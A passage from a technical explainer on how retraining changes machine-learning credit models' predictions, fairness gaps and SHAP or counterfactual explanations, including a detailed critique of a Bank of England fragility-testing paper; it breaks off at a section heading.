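The result here is 0.30, so if a new system's gap is 0.2 smaller than the old one's, the difference may be due to the seed alone. Six runs give only a rough threshold. By the confidence interval for standard deviations given earlier, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.19 to 0.73.

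The seed's influence depends on which fairness gap is measured. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compressed the audio. In a balanced comparison, the seed accounted for 85% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8%. For the age and gender gaps, compression accounted for about 90% of the variation. More varied training data reduced the seed's influence on most measures, but the threshold for the ethnicity gap fell only from 0.30 to 0.28.

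Some fairness scores mostly track overall accuracy. In the accent test, the ratio of the worst group's error rate to the best group's had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall error rate. A tester should therefore report each group's error rate next to any combined score.

### Assembling the case set

A lender's case set needs several parts, each with its own results:

| Cases | Where to find them | What to compare across models |
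|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicants | A random sample of recent applications that played no part in training | Accuracy and the disagreement rate |
| Applicants near the decision threshold | Applications whose average score from several models is close to the threshold | How often the decision changes |
| Subgroups | Groups that the law protects and groups with few training records, split by outcome where possible | Error rates, flip rates and fairness scores |
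| Foreseeable shifts | The latest months, a new region, a new product or a past recession | The level and spread of accuracy |
| Matched pairs | Copies of real applications with one detail changed | How far the score moves, and in which direction |

The ordinary sample comes first because it determines which models are comparable. The other samples measure how those models behave, so a model should not be removed from the comparable set just because it did badly on a stress test. Removing it would hide the variation the test was meant to find.

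The tester can use a few extra models to select applicants near the threshold, then leave those models out of the rest of the test. Selecting cases on which the tested models themselves disagree would exaggerate their disagreement rate. Even a fair selection contains a much larger share of borderline cases than the lender normally receives. Suppose borderline applicants make up half the test set but only 8% of real applications, and two models disagree about 25% of them and 1% of the rest. The raw disagreement rate is 13%. Weighting each group by its share of real applications gives 0.08 × 25% + 0.92 × 1% = 2.9%, which is the rate the lender should expect.

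For each subgroup, the tester can work out the number of cases needed to keep chance variation in accuracy below a chosen level:

cases needed = average of p(1 − p) ÷ (acceptable standard deviation)²

With an average of 0.08, the lender needs 0.08 ÷ 0.01² = 800 cases to limit the contribution of chance to one percentage point. If it has only 200 such applicants, chance will contribute about two points. The lender can collect more cases or report the result as uncertain, but merging the group into a larger one may hide the instability.

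The tester should also write down the groups, shifts and main measures before seeing any results, because among 20 stress tests, one or two may show a wide spread by chance. Ginjala and colleagues chose their main fairness measure in advance, along with a rule for dropping it if the effect was too small or depended on a single seed.

### Failures that nobody thought of

A stress test measures only what its designer thought to test. HANS revealed failures on swapped subjects and objects, which nobody would have noticed if its designers had not suspected that shortcut. Testing more kinds of degraded image doesn't solve the problem, because a model that succeeds on one kind may still fail on another.

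People who know the subject can suggest more cases to test. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, surveyed clinicians about models that predict whether prostate cancer patients will be alive ten years after treatment, and asked which facts about a patient should move the prediction in only one direction. For example, a more advanced stage of cancer should never raise the predicted chance of survival if nothing else changes. A neural network and an XGBoost model trained on the same records both broke this rule, in different ways.

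A lender can ask its loan officers similar questions and turn their answers into matched pairs. Vallon and colleagues checked how the average prediction moved as one fact changed. An average can follow an expert's rule even when individual predictions break it, so the lender should check individual applicants too. Experts can also be wrong, so the lender should investigate a broken rule before concluding that the model is at fault.

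The lender can use the retrained models to find cases that no expert mentioned. It can run the models on thousands of recent applications and have someone read the ones with the highest flip rates. If many come from people with two part-time jobs, that group belongs in the next stress test. This search cannot find a mistake that every model makes, such as the failure on passive sentences, or a problem that is absent from the recent applications.

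D'Amour and Heller expect stress testing to take repeated rounds because both the requirements and the world keep changing. The lender could add cases based on each complaint, reversed decision and new kind of customer. The objection still limits what a pass means, since it shows only that the models behaved consistently on the listed cases, so the list should accompany the result. A failure is easier to interpret, because unstable decisions for one important group are enough to show a problem, even if the designer forgot many other groups.

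## Measuring how much explanations change

Retrained models can all refuse the same loan applicant based on different factors. One might rely on the applicant's low savings and another on the size of the loan. If the lender has to give the applicant a reason, that reason may depend on the random seed. A full fragility test should therefore compare explanations as well as predictions, as Kumar and colleagues did in their Bank of England paper.

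Most such comparisons use feature attribution, a type of explanation that gives each input (or feature) a number for its contribution to a prediction. In a model of default risk, an input gets a positive number if it raised the predicted risk and a negative number if it lowered the risk.

### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP, a common attribution method, starts from a baseline and divides the difference between the baseline prediction and the applicant's prediction among the inputs. Suppose a model uses only savings and loan size. It predicts a 10% risk of default for a typical customer and 30% for an applicant who has low savings and wants a large loan. To divide up the 20 points, SHAP replaces the typical customer's values with the applicant's:

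| Values taken from the applicant | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Savings only | 16% |
| Loan size only | 14% |
| Both | 30% |

Replacing savings first adds 6 points, and replacing it after loan size adds 16. The average is 11, so SHAP attributes 11 points to savings. Loan size adds 4 points or 14, an average of 9. The two attributions add up to the full 20 points. With more inputs, the rule is the same:

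attribution of an input = average change in the prediction when that input is replaced, over all possible orders of replacement

A model with 20 inputs has more than 500,000 combinations to try for each input, so the software usually tries only a sample of them. It also usually replaces the single typical customer with a random sample of past customers and averages the results. Running SHAP twice on the same model can therefore give different explanations.

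### Comparing two explanations

Suppose four retrained models all refuse an applicant. Each predicts a 10% risk for the baseline, and SHAP gives these attributions, in percentage points:

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | +7 | +8 | +14 | +5 |
| Loan size | +5 | +6 | +10 | +4 |
| Missed payments | +4 | +3 | +8 | +3 |
| Income | −3 | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Time at address | +2 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
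| Total | +15 | +15 | +30 | +15 |

Four common measures give different impressions of how closely the other models match Model 1. The rankings ignore the plus and minus signs:

| Compared with Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute difference | 0.8 points | 4.2 points | 2.0 points |
| Rank correlation | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Overlap of the top three inputs | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
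| Agreement in sign | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The average absolute difference is smallest for Model 2, even though it is the only model with a different top three. The difference is largest for Model 3, which has the same inputs in the same order and differs only in the size of the numbers.

Rank correlation compares the order of the inputs:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × sum of squared rank differences ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

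Here n is the number of inputs. In Model 2, missed payments and income swap places, so the result is 1 − 6 × 2 ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9. Swapping savings and loan size would also give 0.9, so the figure doesn't show whether the main reason changed.

The overlap of the top inputs is closer to what an applicant sees, but it ignores their order and can change because of a near-tie. It should also be compared with chance. On average, two random rankings of n inputs have k² ÷ n inputs in common among their top k. For the top three of five inputs, that is 1.8, so an overlap of two is hardly better than chance. For the top three of 30 inputs, it is only 0.3.

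Sign agreement detects the contradiction in Model 4, where the applicant's income raises the predicted risk instead of lowering it. Checking only the top three inputs would have missed this. Sign agreement ignores the size of attributions, so a change from +0.1 to −0.1 counts as much as one from +5 to −5. A tester may therefore want to leave out very small attributions.

A lender should also compare the reasons it would send to applicants. A refusal letter lists only inputs that counted against the applicant, so Models 1 and 2 would produce the same three reasons even though their top three inputs only partly overlap.

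Another useful yardstick is how similar two different people's explanations are within one model. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compared 24 networks per dataset that differed only in the seed. Their attributions were gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes when each input changes slightly. The table shows the average overlap of the top five inputs:

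| Dataset | Different people, same model | Same person, different models |
|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 20% | 27% |
| Taiwanese credit card customers | 55% | 76% |
| US adults' incomes | 46% | 83% |
| Doses of the drug warfarin | 37% | 67% |
| Epileptic seizures | 14% | 12% |

For German credit applicants, retraining the network changed a person's explanation almost as much as switching to a different person. For Taiwanese customers, explanations before and after retraining overlapped by 76%, which is less reassuring given that the explanations for two different customers overlapped by 55%.

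### Separating the explainer's noise from differences between models

If a tester retrains the model and also draws new baseline customers, a change in the explanation could come from either. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, separate the two with different seeds for the model and the explainer:

1. Explain one trained model several times, with new baseline customers each time. Any change is noise from the explanation method.
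2. Explain several retrained models with the same baseline customers and the same sampled combinations of inputs. Any change comes from the models.

The explainer's own noise can be large. On Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers, Hwang and colleagues explained one network's predictions five times, using 100 random baseline customers each time. The top three inputs differed in 49% of comparisons between runs, and the top input differed in 43%. On the much smaller German credit dataset, the top input differed in only 4%. Overall, the explainer caused more disagreement than retraining on the two large datasets, while retraining usually caused more on the two small ones.

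The explanations had seemed stable when measured by the overall distance between the sets of attributions. But many inputs had attributions of similar size, so small changes were enough to reorder them, as in Model 2 above.

A larger baseline reduces these differences. With 1,600 customers instead of 100, the top three inputs on Give Me Some Credit differed in 19% of comparisons. Another common remedy, replacing the customers with a few representative profiles, made repeated runs agree but often gave different results from using the full training data. For a decision tree, the top three inputs differed from the full-data results in 89% of cases, compared with 6% for randomly chosen customers. Testing only whether the runs agreed would therefore have favored the representative profiles.

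Sometimes the tester cannot fix the baseline, for example because a supplier's software chooses it. If the software draws a new baseline independently for every explanation, the tester can subtract the noise:

variance between models = variance of attributions across models − variance across repeated explanations of one model

Suppose the attribution for savings has a standard deviation of 2 points across models and 1 point across repeated explanations of the same model. Differences between the models then account for a variance of 4 − 1 = 3, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

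The result depends on which baseline the tester chooses, even when all models share it. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, used the same baseline for every model, so identical models would have had identical explanations. On credit card data, the top three inputs differed in 51% of model pairs when the baseline was a sample of 100 customers, and in 72% when it was a single average customer. Repeating the test with a second baseline is therefore worthwhile.

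The explanation method also has to stay the same throughout. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2024) found that different methods often disagree, and that data scientists tend to choose between them by improvised rules of thumb. Explanations can also change when the applicant's details change slightly, but a tester can study that separately, without retraining.

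### Identifying a network by its explanations

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, asked whether a simple classifier could tell which of two retrained models an explanation came from. They trained several kinds of model to read handwritten digits and one network, DenseNet-121, to detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. Between runs they changed the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate. They then explained the test images with SHAP and trained a logistic regression to recognise the source of each explanation:

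consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |classifier accuracy − 0.5|

If the classifier can only guess, its accuracy is 50% and consistency is 1. If it is always right, consistency is 0.

| Model | Task | Accuracy on the task | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
| Ten ResNets combined | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| Ordinary network with two hidden layers | Digits | 98.1% | 0.07 |
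| Image network with two filter layers | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| Image network with one filter layer | Digits | 98.3% | 0.03 |
| GaborNet (filters modelled on human vision) | Digits | 95.0% | 0 |
| ResNet18 (a deeper image network) | Digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Three DenseNets combined | Chest X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

The paper's headline figure, an average consistency of about 33%, comes from the single X-ray network. It means that the classifier identified the right model about 83% of the time, not that a third of the explanations matched. Most of the digit networks had far lower consistency, and which setting had changed made little difference.

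A support vector machine separates the classes with the widest possible margin. Like logistic regression, its training problem has a single lowest point, so the seed and data order have little effect on the result. The classifier could identify the source of the support vector machine's explanations only about 53% of the time.

Watson and colleagues attribute the low consistency to the networks rather than the explanation method. Their best evidence comes from a second method, integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the image. Its standard form uses no random sampling, yet it gave even lower consistency (0.17 for the X-ray network), so SHAP's sampling noise cannot be the only cause.

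The consistency score can be low even when explanations differ only in ways a doctor would never notice. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, and a slight but regular difference in a few of them is enough for the classifier to identify a model. Watson and colleagues also describe the classifier's score as training accuracy, which may overstate its performance and so understate consistency.

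Like the trimming level, the consistency score can miss serious differences, because the classifier has no information about which explanations belong to the same case. If retraining swapped Anna's reasons for refusal with Ben's, the score would still be 1. A lender is better off comparing explanations applicant by applicant.

### Explanations change more often than decisions

Brunet and colleagues made that comparison for 1,000 people in each of three datasets on credit and insurance risk. In one experiment they trained 100 networks that differed only in the seed. In another they took the best 36 of 1,224 models with various designs, settings and training samples. They counted a disagreement if two models had different top three inputs, or if any of those inputs pushed the prediction in a different direction. They counted a contradiction if an input in either model's top three pushed the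 prediction one way in one model and the opposite way in the other.

| Dataset | Disagreement, new seed only | Disagreement, varied models | Contradiction, new seed only | Contradiction, varied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51.1% | 79.4% | 2.3% | 36.5% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 2.4% | 11.1% |
| Car insurance claims | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.2% | 13.0% |

With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models disagreed about only 4% to 13% of people, so most people whose reasons changed would have received the same decision from both. Outright contradictions were rare when only the seed changed, but a lender that redesigns its model should expect many more.

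Correlated inputs, like income and savings in the earlier example, are one cause of these changes. Brunet and colleagues show that in linear models, a feature's weight can vary more without much loss of accuracy when the feature is more correlated with another. The weight may even change sign.

Unstable predictions are a poor guide to unstable explanations. On the credit card and insurance data, there was almost no relationship between how much the models' predictions for a person varied and how much their explanations agreed (rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23). On Give Me Some Credit, the relationship was weak to moderate. The selective ensembles paper proves that for any yes-or-no model, another model exists that makes exactly the same decisions but has completely different gradients nearly everywhere. A lender whose models have a low flip rate therefore still needs to test their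 explanations.

### Advice that stops working after retraining

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have been accepted if your savings had been £2,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed that organisations give one to any affected person who asks. An applicant may spend a year saving the £2,000 and still be refused because the lender has retrained its model.

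Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often this happens. They trained a network on each of six datasets, found counterfactuals for it by several methods, and tested them on 100 retrained networks. The invalidation rate is the share of retrained networks that do not give the promised result. These are the rates for the three credit datasets when only the seed changed:

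| Method of finding the counterfactual | German credit | US home equity loans | Taiwanese credit cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total change to the inputs | 56% | 43% | 78% |
| Smallest straight-line distance | 56% | 61% | 72% |
| Step-by-step search within a growing limit | 61% | 11% | 24% |
| Small change that keeps the applicant realistic | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Search among realistic applicants | 35% | 15% | 20% |
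| Stable Neighbor Search | 6–12% | 0% | 4–11% |

Retraining from the same starting weights with one training record removed still invalidated 2% to 55% of the counterfactuals from the first five methods. The highest rate in the study was 94%, on data about epileptic seizures.

Some counterfactuals are expected to fail after retraining, because a search for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary. If retraining were equally likely to move the boundary in either direction, about half of these counterfactuals would fail. A failure rate of 78% suggests that many of them depended on a quirk of the original network that the retrained networks did not share.

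Asking applicants for a bigger change does not reliably solve the problem. In a linear model, moving further past the boundary makes acceptance safer, but a network's boundary can bend back, so a larger change may bring the applicant close to another part of it. The size of the change explained at most 17% of the variation in invalidation on any dataset.

Black and colleagues propose a method called Stable Neighbor Search, which starts from an ordinary counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network is confident and its score changes smoothly. It worked much better but required larger changes from applicants. On the home equity data, its counterfactuals were roughly 6 to 16 times as far from the original application as the ordinary ones. On the German data, they were 1.4 to 3 times as far.

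A lender can run the same check on its own advice by applying the suggested change to the application and counting how many retrained models approve it. If only 60 of 100 do, the lender shouldn't present the change as a route to approval.

### Whether differing explanations are a fault

Researchers disagree about what it means when two equally good models have different explanations. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues argue that explanations should differ if the models work differently (*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, 2026). One model might use a protected attribute such as sex while another makes similar predictions without it. An explanation method that gave both models the same explanation would hide a good reason to choose between them.

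Rawal and colleagues also argue that if two models work the same way on realistic cases, they should have the same explanation. SHAP can violate this because it mixes values from different people, which may create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Two models can agree on every real applicant but differ on the invented ones, and a dishonest developer could exploit this to hide discrimination.

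Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested whether differences between models' explanations match real differences in behaviour. If SHAP ranks income first for one model and savings first for another, changing income should affect the first model more, and changing savings should affect the second more. Among model pairs whose top inputs differed, this prediction failed for 76% on house price data and 66% on wine quality data. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences in explanations often come from the explanation method.

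This is useful evidence against taking every difference at face value, but it is limited. Only 10–12% of model pairs had different top inputs, and no neural network was accurate enough to be included. The check also moves an input by a fixed amount, whereas SHAP compares the applicant with baseline customers, so the two can disagree without either being wrong. LIME, another attribution method, nearly always ranked the same input first for every model. Spieker and colleagues point out that this could mean either that one input really dominates or that LIME hides differences.

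There is evidence that explanations can differ because of noise and because the models themselves differ, so a tester has to find out which applies. Even an accurate explanation of a model may not explain the world. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that produced the data. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds that if incompatible explanations imply the same observations, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. A lender may be able to show that its model relied on savings, but not that low savings cause people to default.

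The cause of the difference between explanations matters to a person who is owed a reason. If the cause is noise, the stated reason may not even describe how the lender's own model reached its decision. In one German credit case, a network gave a 94% probability that the applicant was a bad risk, yet no input ranked in the top three in four or more of five explanations of that same network. The lender needs to repeat the explanation with a larger baseline before sending it, and leave out reasons that keep changing.

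If the models work differently, a reason can be true of the model that made the decision and false of its replacement. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) describes hopes that explanations will help people recognise when to contest a decision and navigate the rules that govern their lives. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs the reason for that decision, so the lender should keep the model and baseline that produced that reason. Someone planning to reapply needs a reason that will still hold after retraining. If every retrained model refuses the applicant but for different reasons, correcting the one problem named in the refusal letter may not be enough to get the loan.

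## A complete test on credit and stock market models

In the Bank of England paper that proposed fragility testing, Kumar and colleagues ran two complete tests, one on credit card customers and one on share prices. They concluded that networks with different settings make similar predictions but have different explanations, and that the predictions become more alike in a financial crisis. Both conclusions depend heavily on how the paper measures similarity.

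### Data and settings

The credit data cover 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan in 2005. The 23 inputs are the customer's credit limit, sex, education, marital status and age, plus six months of repayment records, bills and payments. The networks predict whether a customer will default the following month. In the data, 22.1% of customers did. Every network was trained on the same 80% of customers and tested on the other 20%.

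The stock data are the daily returns of 75 companies in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. The networks predict the return of one company, Whitbread, from earlier returns. They are LSTMs and GRUs, two types of network that process a sequence of days and carry information from one day to the next. Kumar and colleagues tested them on a calm period (2005 and 2006) and on the financial crisis (July 2007 to December 2008).

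| | Credit cards | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Epochs | 60, 100 | 60 |
| Learning rates | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 |
| Units in the hidden layer | 4, 10, 20 | 4, 10, 20 |
| Optimisers | SGD, Adam | SGD, Adam |
| Combinations | 144 | 72 for each type of network |

SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, and Adam is a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight. Training every combination once gave 144 credit networks, which form 10,296 pairs.

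The paper describes the changes as subtle, but the learning rates differ by a factor of 100 and the layer sizes by a factor of five. The seed is the only arbitrary setting, and only 216 of the 10,296 pairs differ in the seed alone. The paper does not report how similar the models in those 216 pairs are, although that comparison matters most because it would directly show the effect of an arbitrary choice.

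### The similarity index and the regression

For each pair of networks, Kumar and colleagues took the average absolute difference between the predictions, and did the same for the SHAP values. The SHAP formula has one value per input for each network, so it compares overall explanations, not the reasons for one customer's result. They then turned each distance into a score from 0 to 100:

similarity = 100 × (largest distance − this pair's distance) ÷ (largest distance − smallest distance)

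The closest pair scores 100 and the most distant pair scores 0. A linear regression then estimated how many points a pair loses when its two networks differ in a given setting. The intercept is the estimated score of a pair that differs in no setting. These are the results for credit:

| | Predictions | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 73.9 | 52.8 |
| Different seed | −8.3 | −3.9 |
| Different learning rate | −3.9 | −3.7 |
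| Different layer size | −6.2 | −3.7 |
| Different optimiser | −3.8 | −2.4 |

According to the regression, two networks that differ only in the seed would score 73.9 − 8.3 = 65.6 for predictions and 48.9 for explanations.

The optimiser figures combine two rows of the original table. The paper lists −1.9 for both Adam and SGD, but a pair with different optimisers always has one of each, so both rows describe the same difference and the software has probably split its effect in half. The table above leaves out epochs because their effect rounds to zero and because the paper reports an effect of epochs for the stock networks even though those all trained for 60.

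In the stock tests, changing the seed had a clearer effect on explanations than on predictions:

| | Intercept, predictions | Intercept, explanations | Different seed, predictions | Different seed, explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, before the crisis | 86.1 | 59.6 | −3.9 | −6.4 |
| LSTM, during the crisis | 88.9 | 52.9 | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| GRU, before the crisis | 85.0 | 52.0 | −1.2 | −8.0 |
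| GRU, during the crisis | 88.8 | 55.3 | −1.1 | −7.4 |

### Why the intercepts cannot be compared

Kumar and colleagues note that the credit intercept for predictions is about 1.4 times the one for explanations, and they take this as a sign that predictions are more alike. But the index stretches each set of distances to fill the range from 0 to 100, so a score depends on the most extreme pairs in its own set. Suppose three pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and then a fourth pair with a distance of 1.0 joins them:

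| Distance | Score among three pairs | Score among four pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 89 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 56 |
| 1.0 | – | 0 |

The first three pairs are no more alike than before, but their average score has risen from 58 to 81. A single credit network that had barely trained could raise the prediction scores in the same way. The intercepts of 73.9 and 52.8 may therefore reflect how extreme the worst pairs were, and the same problem affects any comparison of intercepts from before and during the crisis.

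Effects within one column can be compared, because rescaling multiplies them all by the same factor. Changing the seed affected credit predictions about twice as much as changing the learning rate did, but the two had nearly the same effect on explanations.

Another problem with the intercept is that the grid has no pair with identical settings, which would be the same network trained twice. Apart from small hardware effects, the distance for such a pair would be zero and its score at least 100, but the regression predicts 73.9. The regression subtracts a fixed number of points for each difference, while in practice the first difference accounts for most of the effect, as it did in Summers and Dinneen's image networks. A typical pair in the credit grid differs in several settings and would score about 59 for predictions and 44 for explanations.

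The seed's effect is also diluted because two networks with the same seed but different layer sizes start from different weights. Each credit network shares its seed with 35 others, but only 11 of those have the same layer size, so most "same seed" pairs started from different weights.

### How certain the seed's effect is

The regression treats the 10,296 pairs as independent, although they come from only 144 networks. This usually makes standard errors too small, as *Dyadic Regression* (2019) warns. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) offers a correction.

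Kumar and colleagues do not report corrected errors, but it is possible to work out how large the correction would have to be to make an effect statistically insignificant at the 5% level:

| Effect of a different seed | Estimate | Reported standard error | Increase in the error that would remove significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit predictions | −8.3 | 0.6 | 7.1 times |
| Credit explanations | −3.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 times |
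| LSTM predictions before the crisis | −3.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 times |

The effect on credit predictions would probably remain significant after correction. The effect on credit explanations is less certain, since in the earlier example with ten models the correct standard error was more than three times the naive one. The effect on stock predictions is too uncertain to rely on, and the effects in the other three stock tests were not significant even before correction.

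If the standard errors come from the usual formula, they imply that the settings account for only about 4% of the variation in prediction similarity between credit pairs and 1% of the variation in explanation similarity. One reason may be that the regression records only whether two learning rates differ. It treats 0.001 and 0.0001 the same as 0.001 and 0.00001, so it cannot show whether one extreme setting produced most of the distant pairs.

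### Whether the networks had learned anything

The credit networks were about 78% to 80% accurate. A trivial model that predicted "good credit" for everyone would be almost as accurate, because 77.9% of the customers did not default. The paper compared explanations only from networks with more than 78% accuracy. If the 6,000 test customers had the same mix as the full data, a network could meet this threshold by getting about eight more customers right than the trivial model. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (2026), which uses the same data, includes the trivial model among its baselines, and a fragility test should include it too.

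The networks' squared error suggests that they did learn something. It averaged 0.13, whereas giving every customer the same 22.1% risk would produce an error of 0.221 × 0.779 = 0.172. Accuracy doesn't reflect this improvement because it counts only whether a score falls on the right side of the threshold. Because 0.13 is an average, some networks may still have learned very little, and their explanations would be close to arbitrary.

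AUC would have been a better measure for choosing comparable networks because it separates good models from useless ones much more clearly. The trivial model scores 0.5, while in *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit datasets, logistic regression reached 0.735 on the Taiwanese data and boosted trees reached 0.786.

There is less reason to trust the stock networks. The paper reports that their average loss was 0.066 before the crisis and 0.11 during it. Whitbread's daily returns had a standard deviation of about 1.7%, so always predicting the average return would give an average squared error of about 0.0003. The networks either used rescaled returns or forecast very poorly, and a reader cannot tell which without the loss of a simple forecast on the same scale.

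### The most important input

Pay_0, the customer's latest repayment status, was the most important input in only 34% of the more accurate credit networks. Sex was the most important in 9%, or 12% according to a later passage. Kumar and colleagues warn of moral hazard, because a developer could train many networks and present the one whose explanation looks most acceptable. The developer could replace a network that relied mainly on sex with an equally accurate one in which repayment status mattered most.

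However, the paper also reports that Pay_0 was the *least* important input in 34% of the networks. If importance meant the size of an input's effect, it would be odd for Pay_0 to rank first out of 23 in a third of the networks and last in another third. The figures make more sense if the ranking ran from the most positive average SHAP value to the most negative. Pay_0 would then have been at one extreme or the other in 68% of the networks, and its importance may have been far more consistent across networks than the headline figure suggests.

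The average of signed SHAP values can also change sign because of the choice of baseline customers, even if the networks behave the same way. Suppose every network adds 5 percentage points of risk for each month a payment is late. If the baseline customers paid 0.1 months later on average than the test customers, the average SHAP value is −0.5 points, and if they paid 0.1 months earlier, it is +0.5 points. Kumar and colleagues used a subset of the test customers as the baseline, so the two groups should have similar averages, and the sign could depend on which customers were in the subset. If the subset changed between networks, some of the reversals they found may be noise.

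Averaging the absolute values avoids this problem. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) added up absolute SHAP values for 100 XGBoost models trained on the same Taiwanese data with different seeds. The credit limit ranked first in 96 of them. Agreement across the full rankings was 0.98 on a scale where 1 means identical, but inputs in the middle were much less stable, with one moving between 15th and 61st place.

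These results are compatible with the ones for networks. XGBoost usually depends less on its seed than networks do. Lin and Wang also split each repayment status into separate yes-or-no inputs, which spread the importance of Pay_0 over several inputs and may explain why the credit limit overtook it. But the results show that instability in the explanations does not come from the data alone.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares types of model more directly. On a task with 47 inputs, it compared the top five inputs for all 190 pairs of 20 seeds, measuring overlap as the number of shared inputs divided by the number that appear in either list. The average overlap was 0.38 for a neural network and 0.76 to 0.80 for two kinds of tree ensemble. These averages correspond roughly to sharing fewer than three of the top five inputs for the network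 and more than four for the tree ensembles. This supports the claim that a network's main reasons are unusually sensitive to the seed.

### The comparison with logistic regression

Kumar and colleagues found that logistic regression was about as accurate as the networks and had stable explanations. They varied the regression by changing the solver (the method for finding the best weights) and the penalty on large weights. But logistic regression normally has only one optimum for a given penalty, so good solvers will find the same weights.

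The paper also compared SHAP values for the networks with weights for logistic regression. Changing the baseline customers can flip the sign of a SHAP value but not the sign of a weight, which doesn't depend on a baseline. Computing SHAP values for both types of model would have been fairer.

A harder test is to change the training data, which moves the best weights. Cooper and colleagues did this with the Taiwanese data, training 101 models of each type on resampled records and declining to decide about customers on whom the models agreed too little:

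| Model | Customers without a decision |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.1–2.5% |
| Random forest | 24–28% |
| Single decision tree | 57–60% |

Logistic regression's decisions are thus also stable when the data change. The model was about 81% accurate, slightly better than the Bank of England paper's networks, although the test customers were different. But it predicted default for only about 7% of customers, while 22% defaulted, and when a model rarely predicts default, its decisions have less room to change between retrainings.

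Its explanations may be less stable, because a customer's six monthly bills are likely to be correlated and resampling could shift weight from one to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no complete ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be both stable and faithful to the model. In one experiment, 50 models differed only in the seed, and the relative order of 23% of input pairs was unstable. When each model also had different test cases, the share rose to 37%. Kumar and colleagues avoided that extra source of variation by using the same test set for every credit network.

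### Do different firms' models converge in a crisis?

Disagreement among equally good models is a danger to individual borrowers, but too much agreement can endanger the financial system. If many banks' models recommend selling the same shares on the same day, the banks' sales may push the price down further. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a Bank of England speech about possible future trading systems, Hall warned that deep learning could make markets more efficient in good times but also brittle and highly correlated.

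To study this, Kumar and colleagues treated each network as a market participant. They calculated the correlation between the predictions of every pair and drew a link between two networks if their correlation was in the top quarter. A network's degree centrality is the share of other networks to which it has a link. The average rose in the crisis:

| Networks | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
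|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| GRU | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Both types together | 0.24 | 0.59 |

The cut-off makes these figures hard to interpret. Average centrality equals the share of pairs that are linked, so if exactly the top quarter of pairs are linked, the average is 0.25 whether the correlations are high or low. All three figures from before the crisis are close to 0.25.

The higher figures probably come from rounding. The paper rounds correlations to one decimal place when it sets the cut-off, which can create ties. Suppose four pairs have correlations of 0.52, 0.96, 0.97 and 0.99. The last three round to 1.0, so the share with a link is 75% instead of 25%. Correlations of 0.12, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.29 would also give 75%, because the last three round to 0.3. The measure shows that many correlations were bunched near the cut-off, but not whether they were high. The printed formulas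 don't establish whether rounding is the cause, since one of them, taken literally, links every pair.

Even a real rise in correlation would not prove that the networks had started to behave more alike. Suppose each prediction is the sum of a response to the market that all networks share and a part that is specific to one network. Then:

correlation = shared variance ÷ (shared variance + specific variance)

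If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5. If market swings double and the networks respond in proportion, the shared variance becomes four times as large and the correlation rises to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, even though the networks have not changed. The two tests also used different training periods, so the crisis was not the only difference between them.

The test also gives little evidence of how likely such herding is among different firms. All the networks used the same code and training data, while real firms have different data and objectives. The networks did not trade, so their predictions could not move prices. The concern remains reasonable, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* of April 2025 set out plans to expand the monitoring of AI-related risks.

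### Which findings survive

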